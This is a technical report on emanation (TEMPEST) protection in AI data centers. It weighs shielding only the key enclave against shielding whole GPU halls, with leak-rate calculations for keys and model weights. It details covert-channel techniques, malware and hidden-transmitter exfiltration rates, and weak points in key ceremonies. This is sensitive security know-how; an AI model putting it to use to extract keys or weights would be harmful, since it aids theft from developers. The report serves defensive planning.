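# Emanation protection in AI data centers: shielding the key-management rooms instead of the whole GPU halls

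## Background: how equipment leaks information, and the proposal to shield only the keys

Electronic equipment gives off unintended signals. A wire carrying a changing current acts as a small antenna, a power supply draws more current when the chip it feeds works harder, and a coil under a changing load hums. When such signals reveal the information the equipment is processing, engineers call them compromising emanations. TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study and control of these emanations, and for the standards that limit them. For most of its history, the field dealt with cipher machines, embassies and military headquarters. It now also covers AI data centers because they hold model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's consent, and developers have to guard against foreign intelligence services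 that want a copy.

Electronic equipment can leak information when its circuits switch. A digital circuit represents ones and zeros as two voltages, and each change between them takes a short pulse of current, so the pattern of pulses depends on the data. Each pulse radiates a little radio energy, and some energy also passes into nearby metal. *TEMPEST*, a history that the US National Security Agency wrote in 1972 and declassified in 2007, lists power lines, telephone lines and water pipes among the conductors that can carry this energy away. According to the history, the radiated signal can travel half a mile or more, and the conducted signal a mile or more.

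Equipment also leaks information in ways that can be detected without an antenna. In cipher machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving. A microphone in the same room could pick up a machine's sounds well enough for an analyst to exploit them, and ordinary acoustic tile made eavesdropping easier by removing echoes. An indicator lamp may flicker with the traffic on a line. A chip warms as it works, but its temperature changes too slowly to carry much information. These leaks proved difficult to suppress. NSA describes how engineers altered teletypewriters so that all the relays operated at once and produced one voltage spike per character instead of five. The size of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts continued to read the text.

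According to *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Bell Labs engineer discovered by accident during the Second World War that encryption equipment leaks information. He was testing the equipment for the US military when he noticed a distant oscilloscope reacting to it, and he found that he could read the message from the screen. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers recorded signals for an hour about 80 feet from a working cipher center in New York. Within a few more hours, they had recovered about 75 percent of the text. Senator Wyden's office (2026) released the memo in March 2026 with a letter asking Congress's audit agency to look into the threat, which the agency had last reviewed in 1986.

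### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is information that leaks as a by-product of normal operation, without an insider's help. Sella Nevo of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. RSA encryption raises a number to a secret power. An efficient method goes through the secret's binary digits, squaring at every digit and also multiplying when the digit is a one. Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power draw and sees "square, multiply, square, square, multiply" can write down 1, 0, 1 and continue until they have the whole key. Nevo says this takes minutes. The attack is old and careful software now avoids the pattern, but it shows how a correct calculation on an untampered machine can reveal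 its key.

In a covert channel, malicious software or hardware inside a system deliberately sends data out over a path not meant for communication. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists several that researchers have demonstrated. In one, malware uses a computer's memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, to transmit at 2.4 GHz, a Wi-Fi frequency. The computer needs no Wi-Fi hardware for this.

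An air gap, meaning the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, does not stop emanations, because they don't travel over the network. It does not reliably keep out malware either, since even an isolated system needs software updates and, for AI, training data, which can carry malware in. RAND cites a count by the security company ESET of 17 malware frameworks that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. An air gap is still worth having, because getting in is much harder without a network connection.

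The distinction affects what an attacker can hope to collect. A side channel gives him whatever the circuit is handling, mixed with everything else that is running, at a rate he does not set. Malware with a covert channel can search the machine for the most valuable short secret, send that first, and repeat it until the receiver has every bit. Encryption helps against side channels because, as Jaikaran and Benson point out, an eavesdropper who picks up emanations from encrypted data gets only ciphertext. It helps much less on a chip that has to decrypt data to compute with it, and it does nothing against malware that reads the data after decryption. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted exist, but they require much more computation. Shielding weakens both kinds of leak, which is a large part of its appeal.

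### Decibels and full protection

Engineers express attenuation, the amount by which a barrier or distance weakens a signal, in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB reduces the signal's power by a factor of ten. If a circuit radiates one microwatt and the walls around it provide 60 dB, the power falls by a factor of a million, and one picowatt gets out. In open space, the power reaching an antenna falls with the square of the distance, so reducing the power by a factor of a million has the same effect as moving the antenna a thousand times farther away. An eavesdropper who could read the signal from 300 meters without the walls would need an antenna 30 centimeters away with them. Decibels add, so a 40 dB wall and a stretch of empty ground that provides another 20 dB together weaken the signal as much as a 60 dB wall.

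Full protection combines several measures because signals can escape by several routes. The room sits inside a shielded enclosure of continuous metal that covers the walls, floor and ceiling. The door has conductive seals, since signals can leak through a narrow gap. Filters on the power lines let the supply current in but keep the faster fluctuations that carry data from getting out. Data connections use optical fiber instead of copper because glass does not conduct stray currents. The enclosure is surrounded by controlled space, where nobody can set up a receiver unnoticed. The exact limits that equipment and rooms must meet are not public.

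Enclosing equipment in metal caused problems from the start. Bell Labs built a shielded and filtered version of its wartime machine, but had to encapsulate it almost entirely to contain the signals. Heat built up inside, maintenance became extremely difficult, and operators had trouble reaching the controls. The Signal Corps turned it down and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. A rule from the 1950s required stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals would mask one another, or get a waiver. NSA concedes that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary, and that it was the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain.

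Cost has limited the use of TEMPEST measures ever since. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), the audit the senator's letter refers to, found the countermeasures very costly and called for better evaluations of where the military needed them. In that sense, shielding some rooms more than others is an old idea.

### The proposal and its two premises

In an AI data center, the proposal is to limit the expensive protection to a few small rooms, called the key enclave. The enclave contains the hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store encryption keys and use them without releasing them). It also contains the space for key ceremonies (the witnessed procedures for creating or restoring a root key) and the vault for checkpoints (the saved copies of a model's weights). The enclave gets all four protections: a metal enclosure, filtered power, fiber and controlled space.

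The accelerator halls, the large rooms of GPUs or similar chips where models train and run, get lighter measures. RAND describes some suitable ones for stopping the simplest TEMPEST attacks: keeping machines that handle weights out of rooms with untrusted devices, out of sight of windows, and away from thin walls shared with a space outsiders can use. Staff can also remove speakers, cameras and Wi-Fi modules, and leave their phones outside. Jaikaran and Benson observe that data centers are already at a distance from the public and run many machines at once, so their signals partly mask one another.

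No published standard appears to describe exactly this split, and no named person or organization seems to have proposed it. It is best understood as a design that combines documented parts and depends on two premises.

- **The weights are too large to leak.** An attacker who can collect only a trickle of data through walls and power lines would never finish copying a frontier model.
- **The small secrets can stay inside the key enclave.** Anything short enough to leak through such a trickle, above all an encryption key, never has to enter the hall.

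Shielding only the key-management rooms is enough only if the weights cannot leak from the GPU hall and the keys can be kept out of it. If either condition failed, the hall would need full shielding.

RAND supplies the reasoning for shielding only the keys, though it does not draw that conclusion itself. It reports that many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and such channels are slow, but that an attacker could use a side channel to take a key that decrypts them. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and a one-terabyte model is about 30 billion times larger. Attacks on keys are also well documented. In one of RAND's examples, researchers outside the room extracted decryption keys from electrical emanations with equipment that cost $3,000.

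The premise about size is expert opinion, as the phrase "considered by many" indicates, and RAND did not measure what an accelerator emits. It drew on interviews with 32 specialists and notes that side-channel attacks were among the subjects on which their answers differed most. But anyone who knows the leak rate and how much of a model a thief needs can check the premise with arithmetic.

The premise about small secrets looks weaker. Chips have to compute on decrypted weights, so something in the hall must be able to decrypt them. RAND itself recommends confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted outside the chip, using a key that the protected part of the processor generates and stores. If that processor is a GPU, the key is in the hall. Some other valuable secrets are also short. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation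 or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems.

### Who would want it

The demand comes from the top of a scale that RAND proposed for AI developers. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Protection against emanations |
|---|---|---|
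| SL1 | Amateurs | No specific measure |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | No specific measure |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | No specific measure |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | Measures against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Advanced side-channel measures, and protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information |

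A developer aiming for SL3 has little reason to consider shielded rooms. Jaikaran and Benson judge that attackers need indirect collection only in the most unusual circumstances, because ordinary hacking works well enough. It also remains unclear how much skill a real attack would take or how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to the field. But if a developer aiming for SL5 succeeds in closing the network routes, a determined state is left with the unusual methods. Passive listening appeals to intelligence services because it leaves no malware for the victim to find. The likely customers for shielding only the keys are therefore the few companies training frontier models, and governments that want those models protected from other governments.

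GPU halls are difficult to shield because of their size. For example, a room 5 meters square and 3 meters high has 110 square meters of wall, floor and ceiling to cover in metal, while a hall 100 meters by 50 and 10 meters high has 13,000. The hall may also draw tens of megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. As with the overheated cipher machine, this heat has to be removed through the shield, and every duct or pipe that carries it must pass through without letting radio signals escape.

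RAND does not offer the split as an alternative to protecting the whole hall. At SL5 it asks for protection equivalent to the top-secret standard for any system that contains the weights or has access to them, which on a plain reading includes the accelerators. It says that the "protected setup" around the weights may be an entire data center, and that nobody can reach SL5 at present. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard, has since begun to turn the level into requirements. An operator who adopts the split would give the hall roughly the SL4 treatment for emanations and claim, based on the two premises, that this is enough against SL5 attackers.

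## What the key enclave holds and how it is protected

A hardware security module (HSM) encrypts data far too slowly to process a checkpoint of a terabyte or more. Operators therefore arrange their keys in layers. The HSM keeps a long-lived key that encrypts only other keys, while faster machines encrypt the checkpoints themselves. The usual sequence is:

1. The HSM generates a key-encryption key from a source of electronic noise and stores it. Nobody can export this key in the clear.
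2. When a training run saves a checkpoint, a server obtains a fresh data-encryption key, usually 32 random bytes, and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
3. The HSM encrypts the data-encryption key under the key-encryption key, which engineers call wrapping. With the standard AES method, the wrapped key is 40 bytes long. It can sit on the same disk as the checkpoint because only the HSM can unwrap it.
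4. The server erases its unwrapped copy of the data-encryption key.
5. To load the checkpoint later, a machine sends the wrapped key to the HSM. The HSM checks the machine's authorization, unwraps the key and returns it over an encrypted connection.

If an accelerator requests the key, step 5 sends it out of the enclave and into the hall. The other steps can all happen inside the enclave.

Layering makes it easy to change keys. If an operator cuts a one-terabyte checkpoint into a thousand pieces and gives each piece its own data-encryption key, the wrapped keys take up 40 kilobytes. Replacing the key-encryption key then means re-wrapping those 40 kilobytes instead of re-encrypting the terabyte. But a thief who copied the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped keys before the replacement can still decrypt them by obtaining the old key-encryption key, so the operator has to guard that key, and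 every backup of it, for as long as the old model is worth stealing.

The key-encryption key is the most valuable key in the building, and it also gives an eavesdropper the fewest operations to record. A side-channel attacker usually has to combine many traces, each a recording of one operation with the same key, to distinguish the key from noise. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting a one-terabyte checkpoint under a single data-encryption key takes 62.5 billion operations with that key. Splitting the checkpoint into a thousand pieces, each with its own key, reduces this to 62.5 million per key. In the same time, the key-encryption key unwraps only a thousand short keys, or just one if the operator adds a middle layer in which a single key per checkpoint wraps the keys of its pieces.

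A stolen key is useless without the ciphertext it decrypts. The ciphertext is as large as the weights, so it is no easier to leak through a slow physical channel. But a thief could carry it out on a disk, or copy it from a backup that staff guarded less carefully because it was encrypted.

### The key ceremony

An HSM can break, and an operator who loses the only copy of a key-encryption key loses every checkpoint that depends on it. The operator therefore needs a backup, but one that no single person can take. Organizations create it by holding a key ceremony for the root key, the key at the top of the hierarchy. In a small installation the root key is the key-encryption key, and in a larger one it wraps several key-encryption keys.

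The backup usually relies on secret sharing, which divides a key into shares so that a quorum can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing about it. In a scheme where any three of five officers can rebuild the key, the HSM treats the key as a number *s*, picks random numbers *a* and *b*, and forms the curve *f(x) = s + ax + bx²*. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number so that the shares don't leak partial information about *s*. The officers receive *f(1)* to *f(5)*. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore *s*, its value at zero, while two points leave every possible *s* equally likely.

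The table follows a typical ceremony and marks where a secret could escape at each step.

| Step | What happens | Where a secret could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Staff start an offline computer from read-only media, and witnesses check its seals and software | No key exists yet, but malware that the witnesses miss could run a covert channel later |
| Quorum | Officers insert smart cards and type their PINs | Keyboard cable, sound of the keys, card reader |
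| Generation | The HSM creates the root key | The HSM's power line and case |
| Splitting | The HSM writes one share to each officer's card | Card reader and its power supply; screen or printer if officers keep paper copies |
| Check | The screen shows a fingerprint of the key, which witnesses compare and sign | Screen, though the fingerprint does not reveal the key |
| Backup | Officers seal the cards for separate safes, and staff load a wrapped copy into a second HSM | Very little, because the copy is ciphertext |
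| Restoration | A quorum returns its shares to a new HSM | The same places as in splitting |

If an officer types a share on a keyboard or reads it from a screen, an eavesdropper needs only one recording to get the share. Leaks through the power supply of the HSM or the card are usually fainter and take many repetitions to exploit, but a ceremony performs each operation only once or a few times. It would therefore make sense to design the ceremony first so that no share is displayed or typed, and then to address leaks through the power supply.

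Splitting the key protects against dishonest officers, but much less against eavesdroppers. All five shares cross the same card reader within an hour or so, and unless the HSM encrypts its link to the cards, someone who can read that link gets the whole quorum. Many people also know the ceremony schedule, so an adversary can have a receiver ready.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets some of the conditions for a key ceremony but does not provide a script. It requires two people to authorize operations on the protected models or on the keys that protect them, and suggests enforcing this with split knowledge, so that neither person can authorize an operation alone. It also bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from areas that handle protected information. This complicates key ceremonies, which organizations often film as evidence that everyone followed the script. ICANN, which coordinates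 the internet's domain names, streams its own. An operator who wants to keep the ban and still film the ceremony would have to make an exception for one offline camera and think carefully about what it can see.

### The power-LED attack of 2023

A device's power light can reveal a cryptographic key to a camera. In *Power LED Side-Channel Attack*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) described how researchers filmed the light on a smart-card reader with an internet-connected surveillance camera and recovered a 256-bit signing key from a government-approved card. The light dims slightly whenever the card draws more current, because the supply voltage dips. Many cameras read out an image row by row, so when the light fills the frame, a single frame contains a series of brightness measurements.

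The researchers needed favorable conditions. They had to record 65 minutes of video while the reader performed the same operation without a break. They had to turn off the room lights to record from about 60 feet away, but could leave them on at about 6 feet. The attack also required a card that already had a side channel, and they used one that researchers had broken in an earlier attack called Minerva. Schneier did not expect the technique to recover keys in the real world anytime soon.

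A key ceremony would not normally include an hour of continuous signing, so the attack is more useful as a warning about equipment than as a description of what a spy would do. In a second demonstration, the researchers took a key from a phone by filming the light on a USB speaker plugged into it. The speaker performed no cryptography and leaked the key only because it shared the phone's power. An inspection limited to the HSM and the card reader would miss this kind of leak from other devices on the same power supply. Opaque tape over the light stops the optical version of the attack.

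### What HSM validation leaves out

The card in that attack had government approval, and HSM buyers rely on similar approval. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and accredited laboratories test products against it at four levels. The tests include whether the module implements its algorithms correctly, how it controls access, and how keys enter and leave. At Level 3 and above, the module must also erase its keys when someone opens the case.

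Emissions are a gap in this program. FIPS 140-3 has a section on non-invasive attacks, which include power and electromagnetic analysis, but it leaves the pass criteria to a separate list of approved test metrics. When NIST, the US standards institute, published that list in 2020, it included no approved metrics. Certificates have typically marked the section as not applicable. FIPS 140-3 also dropped the requirement in the previous version, FIPS 140-2, that modules meet the ordinary US limits on radio interference. Those limits protect radio reception, so they cap the strength of emissions regardless of whether those emissions vary with the key.

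A buyer can get better evidence from the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme in which laboratories attempt side-channel attacks on smart cards and similar chips. Many HSM vendors build in countermeasures, such as mixing random values into each calculation, and an HSM with strong countermeasures depends less on the room's shielding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as a minimum only for the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, and leaves other uses to existing government frameworks and the operator's own policy.

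A shielded room would still be worth having even if the HSM produced no emanations. Validation covers only the module itself. The keyboard, the screen, the card reader and the server that encrypts checkpoints are outside it, and the ceremony table shows that most of the easy leaks are there. A shielded room covers all of this equipment, including anything staff add later. It does not stop a recorder hidden inside the room from collecting data, but it does prevent the recorder from transmitting that data.

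### The shielded room

Although the limits for TEMPEST equipment are secret, the construction rules for a high-grade shielded room are partly public. The National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, became public after a freedom-of-information appeal. It covers frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the engineering trade magazine In Compliance, the required shielding reaches 100 dB at 10 GHz.

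If an eavesdropper could read a signal from 300 meters away without shielding, a room with 100 dB of attenuation would reduce that distance to 3 millimeters, and a room with 60 dB would reduce it to 30 centimeters.

A room's attenuation depends on the frequency and the type of field. Close to a circuit, the electric and magnetic fields behave separately. Farther away, they travel together as a plane wave, which is ordinary radio. The table lists NSA's test frequencies with attenuation figures from two sources. The first is ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), the data sheet for a modular room sold for NSA 94-106 uses. Its figures describe the product's performance, which may exceed NSA's requirements. The second is NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a contract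 template that the US Navy's construction command maintains for rooms under 50 square meters. Designers can change its default values.

| Field | NSA's test frequencies | ETS-Lindgren's room | NAVFAC's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1, 10 and 100 kHz; 1 MHz | 20 dB at 1 kHz; 56 dB at 14 kHz; 100 dB at 100 kHz | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz |
| Electric | 1, 10 and 100 kHz; 1 and 10 MHz | 110 dB from 14 kHz to 30 MHz | 60 dB from 1 kHz |
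| Plane wave | 100 and 400 MHz; 1 and 10 GHz | 110 dB from 30 MHz to 1 GHz; 100 dB from 10 to 40 GHz | 60 dB up to 18 GHz |

Even an expensive shielded room blocks low-frequency magnetic fields poorly. At 1 kHz the commercial room provides only 20 dB, which weakens the field by a factor of ten. Near a small coil, the field falls with the cube of the distance, so an eavesdropper could offset the shielding by cutting the distance to the coil by a little more than half. The room therefore still needs controlled space around it to keep eavesdroppers far enough away.

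The 100 dB class looks like the better choice for a root key that has to stay secret for years. NAVFAC recommends demountable rooms for about 50 dB of protection and a short service life, whereas the National Security Agency requires a room to keep its rated attenuation for at least five years without anyone retightening the bolts.

An operator who cites the wrong document could also end up with far less shielding than intended. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bases its facility rules on ICD 705, the directive US intelligence agencies follow when they build secure rooms. If ICD 705 construction includes radio shielding, it is usually foil between two layers of drywall, and the screws that hold the outer layer puncture the foil. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from a room built to NSA 94-106 and one with ICD 705 walls. The ICD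 705 room had extras such as shielded doors and power filters, but it also had windows, and its contract required only 10 to 30 dB. On average, it provided at least 55 dB less shielding than the other room, a factor of about 300,000 in power, and the largest difference was 80 dB. The comparison involves only two rooms, and the windows explain part of the gap.

#### Getting power, data and air through the wall

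A metal box without openings would be simple to build. Most of the engineering goes into what has to pass through.

**Power.** The National Security Agency requires the power filters to provide at least 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The filters must let the 50 or 60 Hz supply current through, so slow changes in the room's power consumption still show on the line outside. Those changes reveal when the equipment is busy, and malware could vary the load to send signals out. Running the ceremony computer and the HSM from batteries inside the room during a ceremony would hide most of the pattern.

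Data enters the enclave on optical fiber, which passes through a narrow metal tube. Radio waves cannot travel down a tube much narrower than half their wavelength, and they fade by about 32 dB for every tube diameter of length. NAVFAC requires the tube to be at least five times as long as it is wide, which in theory weakens signals by about 160 dB at frequencies well below the tube's limit. Any metal in the tube would undermine this protection, so NAVFAC forbids even the metal strands that strengthen some fiber cables. The tubes are cheap, and *In Compliance* suggests using fiber to avoid the cost of filtering copper data lines, which some projects skip altogether.

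**Air and water.** Air vents use the same principle, with a honeycomb of metal cells a few millimeters wide instead of a single tube. Metal pipes can pick up signals near the room and carry them away, so NAVFAC has builders insert at least 15 centimeters of nonconductive pipe close to the outside of the shield.

Springy copper-beryllium fingers around the door frame close the gap between the door and the wall. They have to touch along the whole edge, and the door breaks the shield whenever it is open. Metal also does little to block sound. In NAVFAC's template, acoustic ratings start at 30, which is described as minimal, and TEMPEST rooms may need 45 or more.

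The contractor then has to prove that the finished room works. Under the National Security Agency's procedure, testers preferably put the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, because a leak would travel in that direction. They check around the whole door frame, the ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach, and test at least once for every 180 square feet of surface. The lowest shielding reading becomes the rating for the whole room.

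All of this is routine at the size of a key enclave. A few HSMs, a ceremony computer and a couple of servers might draw 5 kilowatts, so designing for 10 kilowatts leaves a comfortable margin. The smaller of the two filter sizes in NAVFAC's template, 60 amperes, carries about 22 kilowatts on a three-phase supply at 208 volts. Removing 10 kilowatts of heat with air that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 0.8 cubic meters of air per second. At 3 meters per second, the speed at which NAVFAC rates its vents, that flow needs two honeycomb panels about 53 centimeters square, one for incoming air and one for outgoing. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions for Data Centers*, a sales brochure, lists standard filters of up to 1,200 amperes, or roughly a megawatt at 480 volts, and shielded cabinets large enough for a full equipment rack. An operator with a very small installation could put the HSMs in such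 a cabinet and shield a separate room only for ceremonies.

### Does the checkpoint vault need the shielding?

The proposal puts the stored checkpoints inside the shield with the keys. This is hard to justify by the proposal's own reasoning, though it seems natural because the checkpoints are the most valuable files the company owns.

If the vault stores only ciphertext, an eavesdropper might learn when staff save a checkpoint and roughly how large it is, but nothing about the weights, so 100 dB of attenuation around the disks would protect very little.

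An operator might also want the vault to decrypt weights, to test that a backup still works or to move old checkpoints to a new cipher. The weights would then pass through a server in the vault as plaintext. The proposal assumes that weights are too large to leak through emanations, and this assumption is no weaker in the vault, where a server handles the plaintext for a few hours, than in the hall, where servers handle it for months. If the assumption is wrong, the hall is the bigger problem, and shielding the vault would not stop most of the leak. The size argument does not apply to small plaintext files such as adapters (small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves).

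The data-encryption keys are a better reason to shield a vault that decrypts data. A server decrypting a terabyte uses 32-byte keys in billions of operations, and it is probably a general-purpose machine without an HSM's countermeasures. An eavesdropper who recovered those keys and obtained the ciphertext some other way could decrypt the checkpoint. So the shield should enclose the machine that decrypts the data. One server next to the HSMs could do this work, with encrypted data arriving over fiber from disks outside the shield.

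The remaining threat is theft of the disks themselves. A one-terabyte checkpoint fits on a pocket-sized drive, and carrying it out takes far less time than extracting the data through any physical side channel. Encryption is the main defense, because the thief gets only ciphertext. Locks, guards and alarms are still needed, because a thief who has the ciphertext can wait years for the key to leak. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already has rules that suit a strongroom. Two cleared people must be present at all times, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the material lies open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The draft also expects large transfers between its Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems that compute on the weights, to travel on encrypted physical media. Some drives will therefore leave the building during normal operations, and the shielded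 room can't protect them in transit.

Radio shielding adds nothing to this kind of security and can make it harder to achieve. According to In Compliance, installers usually have to take a high-security lock apart and modify it to fit a 100 dB door, which voids the lock's security rating. The usual solution is to add a second door with the certified lock, either across a small vestibule or in a deeper frame. A shielded vault also brings more traffic into the room that holds the HSMs, and every visit to fetch a drive opens the shield and wears the contacts around the door.

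A better arrangement would put the encrypted media in an ordinary strongroom next door and keep the shielded room for the HSMs, the key ceremonies and the one server that decrypts. The shielded room would be smaller, and its door would stay closed longer. Operators who prefer a single guarded perimeter could still keep the media in the shielded room, but the only benefit would be convenience.

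## The size argument: how long weights and keys take to leak

The unencrypted weights stay in the accelerator hall, behind lighter shielding than the keys. The proposal accepts this because a model is very large and physical channels are slow. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the argument in words: terabytes of weights are harder to smuggle out than an idea, which a person can simply remember. In numbers, it is a single division:

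*time = size / rate*

The time a leak takes is its size, the number of bits the thief needs, divided by its rate, the number of bits per second that reach his receiver. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 8 trillion bits. At 5,000 bits per second, the model takes about 51 years to leak, and a 256-bit key takes about 0.05 seconds.

This calculation covers covert channels only. Weights that leak through side channels are a separate problem.

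The 5 kb/s figure comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based on a three-week research sprint. The figure is a leak rate that MIRI would tolerate, not a measurement. MIRI was asking how inspectors could enforce an international agreement on AI in a data center whose owner might cheat. It concluded that a cheat could do little with a few kilobits per second, and that holding leaks to that level would be far cheaper than eliminating them. MIRI chose the figure with bulk data in mind, which matters to any operator who borrows it.

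| Rate | Example | 256-bit key | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 b/s | Malware signaling through USB power | 4 minutes | 18,000 years | 250,000 years |
| 5 kb/s | The leak MIRI would tolerate | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 100 kb/s | Malware signaling by radio through a concrete wall | 0.003 seconds | 65 days | 2.5 years |
| 17 Mb/s | Purpose-built ultrasound link through steel | 0.00002 seconds | 9 hours | 5 days |

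Both models in the table use 8 bits per parameter. A key leaks within minutes at every rate listed, so its size does not protect it. The weights take anywhere from hours to longer than recorded history to leak, depending on the size of the model and the rate a thief can achieve.

### What limits the rate

The Shannon-Hartley theorem sets a ceiling on the rate of any channel with random background noise:

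*C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)*

*C* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which data can arrive with almost no errors. *B* is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency band the sender can use. *S/N* is the signal power divided by the noise power, both measured at the receiver. Real equipment always achieves a rate somewhat below *C*.

The maximum leak rate rises more slowly than signal power. MIRI gives the example of a power cable whose filter lets through a band 10 kHz wide. If the signal is as strong as the noise, at most 10 kb/s can leak. If the signal is 100 times stronger, the limit rises only to about 67 kb/s.

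This matters for the lighter measures in the hall because shielding reduces *S*. Suppose a transmitter uses a 100 kHz band and its unshielded signal arrives 10,000 times stronger than the noise.

| Attenuation | Signal / noise | Ceiling | 256-bit key | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.3 Mb/s | 0.0002 seconds | 70 days |
| 20 dB | 100 | 670 kb/s | 0.0004 seconds | 139 days |
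| 60 dB | 0.01 | 1.4 kb/s | 0.2 seconds | 180 years |
| 100 dB | 0.000001 | 0.14 b/s | 30 minutes | 1.8 million years |

The first 20 dB of shielding cut the signal's power by a factor of 100 but only halve the leak rate. Once the signal is well below the noise, every further 10 dB divides the rate by ten. Light shielding therefore protects the weights only if it pushes the signal below the noise, which depends on the signal's original strength and the receiver's distance.

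The last row also applies to the key enclave. Under the theorem, a receiver could collect a key in half an hour even through 100 dB of shielding. In practice, the receiver would struggle to find such a weak signal, but the enclave still needs strict control over the software inside it.

Heat and magnetism offer very little bandwidth, however well an attacker builds the channel. Magnetic fields, for example, penetrate thick metal only at low frequencies. MIRI leaves both out of its defenses for this reason, which is sensible for an inspector looking for bulk data. An operator with keys in the hall can't ignore these channels, because keys are small enough to leak through them.

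### Malware on ordinary hardware

Malware can turn ordinary computer parts into transmitters. The attacker has to install the malware and put a receiver within range, but doesn't have to plant hardware in the hall.

Most of these channels are very slow. *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) lists fourteen earlier ones, ranging from 0.002 b/s for heat to 4,000 b/s for a hard drive's activity light. The fastest of them would take 63 years to send the trillion-parameter model. New slow channels keep appearing, such as the one in *SPECTER* (2026), which uses a computer's control over USB power and reaches 0.2 to 1 b/s.

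Zhan and colleagues then demonstrated a much faster channel. Malware with an ordinary user's privileges on an office desktop sent 300 kb/s by radio to a nearby antenna, with fewer than 1 percent of the bits wrong. It also sent 100 kb/s through a concrete wall 15 cm thick, with an error rate below 0.5 percent. The computer's metal case limited the range to about 3 meters. When the researchers replaced a metal panel with tempered glass, they could receive the signal from more than 8 meters away. *NoiseHopper* describes a rate of 100 kb/s at about 5.5 meters from a small microcontroller of a kind found in many embedded devices.

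At 300 kb/s, the trillion-parameter model would take about ten months to leak. So the size argument has a limited margin even against software alone, if the attacker can keep a receiver running without interruption within a few meters of an infected machine.

Published rates are usually best cases, though. GSMem, an earlier radio channel, was published at 1,000 b/s. When Zhan and colleagues reproduced it with a cheaper receiver in an ordinary office, 38 percent of the bits received through the wall from one of their two computers were wrong. Random guessing would get 50 percent wrong. Even with ideal error correction, that error rate leaves a usable rate of only about 42 b/s.

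GPUs can transmit as well. Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, ran their software on three consumer graphics cards and measured the magnetic field outside the computer. They reached 133 b/s at a distance of 10 cm, with error rates of about 1 to 3 percent. At 72 b/s, the signal passed through 25 cm of concrete and, in a separate test, out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Error correction lowered the rate to 41 b/s, at which a 256-byte private key takes about 50 seconds to send, and they recovered such a key without errors.

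The same channel would need about 1,900 years to send the trillion-parameter model at its top speed. The magnetic signal also fades quickly, and at 35 cm the error rate had risen to 5.5 percent. But if the computer had no shielding, a radio receiver could pick up the same transmission from 14 meters away at 133 b/s. Other channels reach farther, and *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) reports receiving signals from ordinary video cables up to 87.5 meters away.

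None of these experiments took place in an accelerator hall. Thousands of machines running at once would raise the noise, and metal racks would weaken the signal. But data center GPUs draw more power than the consumer cards that Xiao and colleagues tested, and larger currents produce stronger magnetic fields. Someone would have to measure a real hall to know which effect is larger.

With that caveat, the size argument is strong against attacks that use software on ordinary hardware. The channels that get through a metal shield carry tens or hundreds of bits per second. The fast channels use radio signals, which a shield can block and which have worked over only a few meters. Modest radio shielding and a guarded strip of land around the hall would keep the full weights out of reach of any attack in this group.

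### Hidden transmitters

The argument is weak against an attacker who can plant purpose-built equipment. MIRI collected rates from laboratory demonstrations and added some estimates of its own:

| Path | Rate | Conditions | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound through steel | 17 Mb/s | 63.5 mm thick | 5 days |
| Sound through aluminum | 2 Mb/s | 50 mm thick | 46 days |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kb/s | 0.7 meters | 4 months |
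| Ultrasound through air | 180 kb/s | 6 meters | 17 months |
| Power cables | Several Mb/s | A modem at each end | Weeks |
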